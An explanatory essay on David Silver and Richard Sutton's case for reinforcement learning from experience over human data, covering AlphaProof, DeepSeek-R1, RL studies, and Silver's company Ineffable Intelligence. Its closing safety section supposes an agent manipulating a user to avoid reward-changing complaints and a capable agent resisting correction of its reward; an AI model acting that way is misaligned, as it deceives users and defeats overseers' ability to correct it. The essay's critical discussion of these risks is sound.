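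Finally, the agent would not have to reason as people do. Language models work through problems in written steps, and developers have often trained them to imitate human examples of this. Silver and Sutton think it highly unlikely that human language is the best medium for thought, and expect an agent to find better ones through experience. They also want the agent to plan with a world model, which predicts the effects of its actions. For example, before recommending a gym, a health assistant could predict how the user's heart rate and sleep would change.

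### Who chooses the reward?

Silver and Sutton still think that a single measured signal may be enough to produce broad intelligence, as in the reward-is-enough hypothesis. But they acknowledge that an agent maximising one fixed signal does not look like a general assistant that people can direct to whatever they want, so they propose letting the user adjust the reward.

Suppose a user asks the agent to "improve my fitness". A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and returns a single number based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. A much simplified version would be

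r = w₁ × (fall in resting heart rate) + w₂ × (hours of sleep) + w₃ × (steps taken)

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each measurement counts. The agent learns which recommendations increase r. If the user reports after a few weeks that the programme is exhausting, the system might lower w₃ and raise w₂, and the agent would go on learning with the new reward. The agent chooses actions to maximise r, while the system adjusts r to maximise the user's satisfaction. Silver and Sutton hope that a little human feedback could direct a great deal of learning from measured signals in this way.

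The user's opinion is still the final test, but the user gives it after living with the results, which answers the objection about prejudgement. Learning would still be slow, because fitness changes over months and for many reasons unrelated to the agent's advice, while a program can finish a game of Go in seconds. Silver and Sutton list estimating value from long, unfinished streams as a problem that researchers still have to work on.

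Physicists at the Heidelberg meeting raised the same difficulty. Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad said that an RL system could in principle learn to control the magnets that steer protons around the Large Hadron Collider, but one mistake could melt the beam pipe. Kyle Cranmer said that RL works well when experiments are fast and almost free, but real ones take time and money. Silver agreed that RL is not always the right solution. He said people should use it "in areas where mistakes are small", so that a system can learn from small mistakes to avoid big ones. This significantly restricts a method that is supposed to lead to general intelligence, unless the agent can do most of its learning in simulation or in a model of the world.

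### What human data contributed

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the field had good reason to turn to human data. RL agents had mastered backgammon, poker and StarCraft II, but each game came with a simulator and a clear reward. These agents "did not leap the gap" to open-ended problems in the real world, where rewards are harder to define. Human data gave language models the breadth that RL agents lacked, so one model could write poetry, solve physics problems and summarise legal documents. But Silver and Sutton think the field lost the agent's ability to discover knowledge for itself when it made this shift, and they want to combine that ability with the breadth of language models.

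Silver and Sutton add in a footnote that experience and human data "are not exact opposites". A dog learns entirely from experience, but people are part of that experience. An agent that reads a textbook because doing so helps it reach a goal could also be learning from experience. They oppose a system whose abilities come mainly from reproducing the textbook.

It is not obvious how small a part Silver and Sutton want imitation to play. Steven Byrnes, in the comments on his essay *The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, takes them to mean systems in which all or nearly all behaviour ultimately comes from RL. He contrasts these with current language models, which he describes as getting most of their behaviour from pretraining, with "a bit of RL sprinkled on top". Silver and Sutton may well hope for RL-driven systems of this kind in the long run, but their paper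 and its main example both allow for more human data than Byrnes's reading suggests.

### AlphaProof, DeepSeek-R1 and DiscoRL

The main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. It started with around 100,000 proofs that mathematicians had written over many years. Its RL algorithm then generated about 100 million more by interacting with the proof checker. Silver, who coordinated the project, treated formal mathematics as a game in which a correct proof earns the reward. In 2024 AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students, and the team later published the work in *Nature*. Silver and Sutton say it was the first program to achieve a medal, ahead of systems that relied more on human data.

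AlphaProof is good evidence that imitation alone is insufficient, since it generated about 99.9% of its proofs itself. But it isn't evidence that the human proofs were unnecessary. Silver's team showed that human data was unnecessary in Go by training AlphaGo Zero without any human games. An equivalent test here would train AlphaProof without the 100,000 human proofs. Formal mathematics is also much like a game, because the checker is always right and failed attempts do no harm.

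Silver and Sutton's second example is DeepSeek-R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They quote DeepSeek's statement that, instead of teaching the model how to solve a problem, "we simply provide it with the right incentives". Automatic checks determined the reward, for example by testing whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was correct. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe R1 as the first model with openly available weights to match or surpass OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. They identify as an important innovation its "zero" setting, in which developers apply RL directly to a pretrained model without first training it on worked solutions.

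Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, R1-Zero began with a model that had already learned from a vast amount of human text. It therefore supports the view that a language model can learn to reason without examples of experts' reasoning, but not the view that it can do without human data altogether.

Researchers usually also supply the RL algorithm, the rule by which an agent changes in response to its experience. DiscoRL, which DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2025, discovers this rule by machine instead. By the time he spoke to the podcast TalkRL at a conference in 2024, Silver had already presented RL algorithms that RL itself had discovered. In the abstract of his November 2025 talk, *The Era of Experience*, Silver (2025) said that DiscoRL had found algorithms "better than any designed by humans". This is further evidence that experience can improve on human expertise,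 in this case expertise about learning. But an agent could use a machine-discovered algorithm and still start from human text, so DiscoRL has little bearing on whether to drop human data. In the same abstract, Silver called the transition to the era of experience "inevitable", a much stronger claim than the paper's "likely cannot".

### What does RL add to a language model?

Yue and colleagues tested whether this kind of RL gives language models new abilities. They compared models before and after RL on pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliable a model is, while pass@256 roughly measures which problems it can solve at all.

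Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others. RL raised the share of problems it solved in a single attempt from 10.2% to 28.3%, but the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. The model had become much more reliable on a narrower range of problems. On the 30 questions of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the pretrained model could solve 23 when given repeated attempts, while a version trained with RL could solve only 19 of those 23 and no others. The researchers found the same pattern in coding and in problems with images.

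Lucky guesses explain little of this. Yue and colleagues read the pretrained model's solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely got right and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them.

The method that many developers use, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), helps to explain the result. The model makes several attempts at a problem and each gets a reward r of 1 or 0. GRPO then calculates how much better or worse each attempt was than the group:

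A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success gets a score of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so training makes the successful answers more likely. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, so this kind of RL can strengthen a solution only after the model has happened to produce it.

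Yue and colleagues think that pretraining both helps and limits the model. There are vastly more possible texts than possible moves in Go, so a model starting from scratch would almost never find a rewarded answer. Pretraining makes useful answers likely enough to find. But answers that depart far from what the model learned in pretraining are mostly nonsense, and RL makes them even rarer. The need for pretraining is a serious problem for anyone who wants to drop human data, though the way it confines the model gives some support to Silver's worry that a system can inherit the limits of the data it began with.

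They also found that a model of the same size, trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, could solve more problems at every number of attempts. Imitation had expanded the set of problems a model could solve, which RL had not done. But DeepSeek-R1 is an AI system that was itself trained with RL, so this doesn't show that imitating people would work as well.

These experiments tested models that give one answer and receive one reward. Yue and colleagues suggest that repeated interaction with an environment might produce new abilities, and cite Silver and Sutton's "era of experience" as a description of that approach. Their results therefore count against the way developers were using RL in early 2025 more than against what Silver proposes.

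### When RL does go further

"ProRL", a paper published the same year, argued in reply that longer RL training can make some problems solvable that the original model could not solve even with extensive sampling. Such findings are hard to interpret because nobody knows exactly what a language model saw in pretraining. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on an artificial language whose rules replace one string of letters with another. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a".

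The researchers then rewarded the model for reducing long strings to the right letter. On hard problems, the step-by-step solution was too long for the space allowed. At the two highest levels of difficulty, the pretrained model solved none of the problems in 1,024 attempts each. After RL, the model reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned valid shortcuts, such as going from "bae" to "a" in one move, and reused them on new problems.

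Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a copy of the model only to imitate its own successful attempts. It improved faster at first but then levelled off. A successful attempt can contain an invalid step that did no damage, and imitation copies that step too. RL also compares successes with failures, so it discourages steps that often appear in failures. This is some of the cleanest evidence for Silver's claim that imitation is insufficient, although the model was imitating itself rather than people.

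But the shortcuts depended on pretraining. When the researchers organised the pretraining examples differently, RL could build different strategies. The experiment shows that RL needed prior knowledge, but because the examples were computer-generated, it doesn't show that the knowledge had to come from people.

Other experiments found that what RL achieves depends on the training that comes before it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on mathematics. Ordinary RL lowered their average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points. Three rounds of a different training method raised it by 9.8 points. Each round began with a teacher's solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of the model's ability, followed by RL. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*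 (2025) found that adding an intermediate stage of training before RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on hard, unfamiliar tasks, with the same total computing power.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that whether RL creates new abilities depends on what the model can already do. If a model occasionally produces complete solutions, RL makes them more frequent. If it has the separate skills but can't yet combine them, RL may teach it to. If it lacks the skills, it probably needs other training first. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some had mastered every separate skill but never produced a complete solution during RL and did not improve. A modest number of examples of how to combine the skills made RL effective.

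This account fits the other results well, and it gives human data a role that Silver and Sutton's arguments about ceilings tend to obscure. Human examples can get RL started on a problem without necessarily limiting how far it can go.

AlphaProof seems to have worked in this way. It started from human proofs, and Silver and Sutton say that interacting with the proof checker let it explore beyond them and solve new, difficult problems. This is evidence that a system can start from human data and go beyond it. But people can already solve olympiad problems, so the medal does not show that AlphaProof went beyond human knowledge.

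The success of language models in mathematics also does not show that imitation alone is sufficient. Qu notes that RL with automatically checked rewards is now a central part of how developers train these models for mathematics. One cannot tell from a correct answer how much of the model's ability came from RL and how much from pretraining.

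## What is he building now, and when does he expect general AI?

Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026, after a sabbatical, to run Ineffable Intelligence, a company built around his argument. It aims to create a system that gets all its knowledge from its own experience. Kahn (2026, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*) cites a person familiar with Silver's thinking, who said he wanted to return to the "awe and wonder of solving the hardest problems in AI". For Silver, the biggest of these is superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than any human and perhaps smarter than all of humanity.

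In April the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion. According to Tech.eu's *Ineffable Intelligence launches with record-breaking $1.1B Seed round* (2026), this was the largest seed round, or first major investment, any European company had received. The venture capital firms Sequoia and Lightspeed led the round, and Google, Nvidia and the UK government's Sovereign AI fund also invested. Sovereign AI (2026) also offers the company access to the UK's largest AI supercomputers. Silver has promised to give away everything he makes from his shares.

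Much of the money will presumably go on computing. Nvidia says RL puts much more pressure on memory and on the connections between processors than pretraining does, because the system has to act, observe, score the result and update itself over and over instead of processing a fixed set of human data. Engineers from Nvidia and Ineffable Intelligence are working together on hardware and software for this. In June Ineffable Intelligence chose Google as its "preferred cloud partner", and Google Cloud (2026) said the company would use one of the largest clusters of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin processors on its service.

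*Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that six senior people had joined the company by early September with the title of cofounder. Four had worked with Silver at DeepMind. Junhyuk Oh, who runs RL at the company, was among the first researchers to use AI to discover new RL algorithms. Kahn takes his arrival as a sign that the company will try to automate some of its own research. Oh, Wojciech Czarnecki and Chris Apps all worked on AlphaStar, the StarCraft program that began by imitating human games.

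The company does not appear to have published any research results. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, June 2026) described it as having "grand ambitions and no product".

### The superlearner

Ineffable Intelligence wants to build a system it calls a superlearner. In the company description it issued with the Google Cloud deal, it says the superlearner will discover everything from elementary motor skills to "profound intellectual breakthroughs" "without relying on human data". It expects the system to rediscover language, science, mathematics and technology and then go beyond them. It compares the importance of such a breakthrough to Darwin's.

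Huang and Lin summarize the plan as "No pre-training. No imitation." in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, written for Sequoia, which invested in the company. They say the company is scaling RL from "a clean base".

Silver's own published remarks do not go quite as far. In the launch statement that Tech.eu quotes, he says the deep question of intelligence is how to discover new knowledge from experience. He told NVIDIA that researchers had "largely solved the easier problem of AI", building systems that know what humans already know, and that the harder problem is building systems that discover new knowledge for themselves. A system that started with human text could still meet that description. But Silver is the chief executive, and the company's description is close to the investors' version, so it is fair to treat learning without human data as his plan.

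This is a much stronger position than the one he took with Sutton in 2025. They wrote that imitation "in isolation" was unlikely to be enough, and their main example, AlphaProof, started from human proofs. The superlearner could fail even if both of those points are right.

There are reasons to try it anyway. If a language model that has read thousands of textbooks produces a proof, it can be hard to tell how much it discovered and how much it remembered. A superlearner that arrived at calculus without seeing a textbook would clearly have discovered it. It also wouldn't pick up mistaken assumptions from human writing.

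The drawback is that the agent has to discover for itself things that a language model gets from its training data. An agent that acts at random in a complicated world will almost never do anything as difficult as proving a theorem, so at first it would learn nothing from a reward for proofs. It would need a series of easier tasks leading up to the hard ones, and starting with motor skills may be a way to provide them.

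Language would be particularly hard to rediscover, because an agent on its own has nobody to talk to. It would probably take several agents that benefit from communicating. Czarnecki has relevant experience from DeepMind, where he worked on agents that learned to cooperate in teams to play capture the flag in a video game. But a language that such agents invented might not resemble English. The agents would still have to learn a human language, or people would have to learn theirs, before anyone could benefit from what the agents knew.

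Huang and Lin support the plan with the record of AlphaGo Zero. They say that removing human pretraining raised the program's rating from about 3,700 to more than 5,000 Elo points. That gives the removal of human data too much credit. AlphaGo Master, which had the same newer network design but started from human games, lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. On the usual Elo formula, such a score corresponds to a gap of

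400 × log₁₀(89 / 11) ≈ 363 points

So a program that started from human games had already made most of the 1,300-point gain.

### A simulated world or the real one?

A system without human data needs a great deal of experience, and much of it will apparently come from simulation. Huang and Lin describe an agent learning "in a world built to teach it", and NVIDIA expects AI to move towards models that learn "through simulation and experience". The company has also advertised a job called "Member of Technical Staff, Simulated Universes".

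Simulation would solve some of the problems that physicists raised with Silver in Heidelberg. A simulated agent can make millions of attempts quickly, and nothing breaks when it makes a mistake. But people have to write the simulator, and what they know goes into it. Its designers would take the rules for how objects move from known physics or make them up.

This limits what the agent could discover there. It could find unnoticed consequences of the rules, as AlphaZero found new strategies in chess, but not whether the rules were wrong about the real world. In a simulator, the machine that Huang and Lin imagine working out the laws of physics from first principles would only work out the laws that programmers had put in. New physics would require real measurements. Mathematics is different because a computer can check a proof without reference to the physical world.

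Sutton, Silver's co-author in 2025, has since taken a position that fits poorly with heavy use of simulation. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they describe their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. They conclude that an agent can never store the right response to every situation, so it has to use approximations and keep updating them as its circumstances change.

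Suppose a delivery robot learns to walk in a simulator that covers dry pavement, rain and snow. It will eventually meet something its designers left out, such as wet leaves on a slope. If it stopped learning when it left the simulator, it will make the same mistake every time. A robot that keeps learning can correct the mistake, so the simulator only has to give it a good start.

Sutton considers the second kind of agent the normal one, and says on the podcast that "all learning is continual". The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Sutton calls this "totally curable" with a training method he helped develop. He and Javed are aiming for a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Silver's company has instead chosen one of the largest processor clusters it could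 get.

Silver's 2025 paper with Sutton argued for continual learning, in which agents learn throughout their lives, and the unnamed person who spoke to Kahn said that Silver wanted to build "an endlessly learning superintelligence". A superlearner could begin in simulation and continue in the real world, but it would have to cross the gap between the two. Silver and Sutton wrote that the RL agents of what they called the "era of simulation" had failed to do this. Ineffable Intelligence is betting that richer simulations and better algorithms will change that. Computer Weekly's *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* calls the use of trial and error for scientific discovery in general "an unproven frontier".

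### What he has said about dates

Silver does not say in his papers on general intelligence when he expects it. Most of his remarks about timing are about other things but are easy to mistake for a forecast of general AI.

Silver's clearest early remark on when general AI might arrive is from 2019, when he told MIT Technology Review that matching the full range of the human mind was "still a long way off". His 2020 forecast to Lex Fridman, which covered at least his own lifetime, was only about how far AlphaZero could keep improving.

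"Reward is Enough" (2021) proposed a path to general intelligence but gave no date for reaching it. Silver and his colleagues did not claim to know how much experience an agent would need, and they could not have calculated a date without that number and some idea of how fast an agent can gather experience.

The 2025 paper sounds more urgent. Silver and Sutton say that the transition to the era of experience is "imminent" and may already have started. They believe that today's technology, with the right algorithms, is a powerful enough foundation for the agents they describe. They expect these agents to surpass every human in many domains, but give no year.

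"Imminent" therefore refers to a change of method. The paper's sketch of the history of AI plots the share of the field's effort and computing power that goes into RL. A rise in that share would confirm the forecast even if the resulting systems were still far from general intelligence. The forecast could also come true if developers trained language models with more and more RL, but that would not show that an agent can manage without human data. Silver later called the transition "inevitable", which also refers to the method and is even less specific about timing.

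He has been no more specific in the company's announcements. He told Google Cloud that he was building an environment for making "first contact" with superintelligence, which he described as AI that "transcends human limitations in science, mathematics, and technology". Neither he nor the company gives a date in that announcement. Huang and Lin have reason to sound optimistic, but they write that "the timeline to superintelligence is uncertain".

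One source does attribute a rough date to the company. NeuronFeed's *Ineffable Intelligence review (2026)* (2026), an entry in a directory of AI products, states that the company believes superintelligence "can be achieved within years", but it does not quote or cite any statement by the company. The entry is also careless, since it lists the lack of a product as a weakness and then recommends the company partly for its "shipped product". The company may well have said something similar, but "within years" could mean three years or thirty, and saying that superintelligence can be achieved is weaker than predicting that it will be.

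Silver evidently thinks superintelligence is close enough to be worth working on now, but that doesn't mean he expects it by a certain year. A researcher could reasonably start such a project even if he saw only a small chance of it succeeding in his lifetime.

### Safety and pace

Silver and Sutton accept that learning from experience will increase some risks. They say an agent that pursues long-term goals by itself needs "a high bar of trust and responsibility" because people have fewer chances to step in. They also mention job losses and say that agents that move away from human data and human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret.

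The superlearner would make the problem of interpretation worse, because people could not read the reasoning of a system that invented its own concepts and language. They can read a language model's reasoning when it is in English, although it is not always a faithful account of how the model reached its answer.

Silver and Sutton weigh these risks against three possible benefits. The first is that an agent that keeps learning can adapt when the world changes, for example when hardware fails or a pandemic alters how people live. It could also notice that its behaviour was distressing people, and stop. But an agent trained in a simulation without people would have had no opportunity to learn what human distress looks like.

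Another benefit, according to Silver and Sutton, is that people could correct a bad reward gradually. If an AI were built to maximise paperclip production, signs of human concern could change its reward before it used up the planet. They compare this to the way people set goals for one another and revise those goals when someone exploits them. They admit that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", so an AI system might still not fully pursue what people want.

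Steven Byrnes, in his 2025 essay on the paper, objected that correcting rewards by trial and error leaves the alignment problem unsolved. The method works only if people notice the error and can still do something about it. In the 2025 paper's example, a fitness assistant's reward changes when the user complains of exhaustion. An agent that can predict the complaint might prevent it by designing a gentler programme, or by persuading the user that exhaustion is a sign of progress. The system that adjusts the reward cannot distinguish between these two cases from the complaints alone.

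Someone will probably notice a mistake in a fitness programme eventually. A far more capable agent could do serious damage before anyone noticed, or could resist correction because a new reward would interfere with its existing goal. Trial and error is a poor way to deal with mistakes that must not happen even once. Silver made much the same point in Heidelberg when he said people should use RL where mistakes are small. Silver and Sutton's comparison with human goal-setting also assumes that the people setting the goals can keep up with whoever is pursuing them, which is doubtful if the agent is superintelligent.

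The last benefit is that physical experiments take time, which Silver and Sutton think may act as "a natural brake" on how fast AI can improve itself. Even if an AI system designs a drug, the trials "cannot be completed overnight".

This brake would be weaker for an agent that learns in simulation. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days because the games didn't have to happen in the physical world. The brake would still slow the testing of drugs and materials. But improving an AI system mostly involves writing and running programs, and the search for better RL algorithms, Oh's speciality, needs computers but no laboratory. More processors would speed up that search, and Ineffable Intelligence has arranged to have a large number of them.
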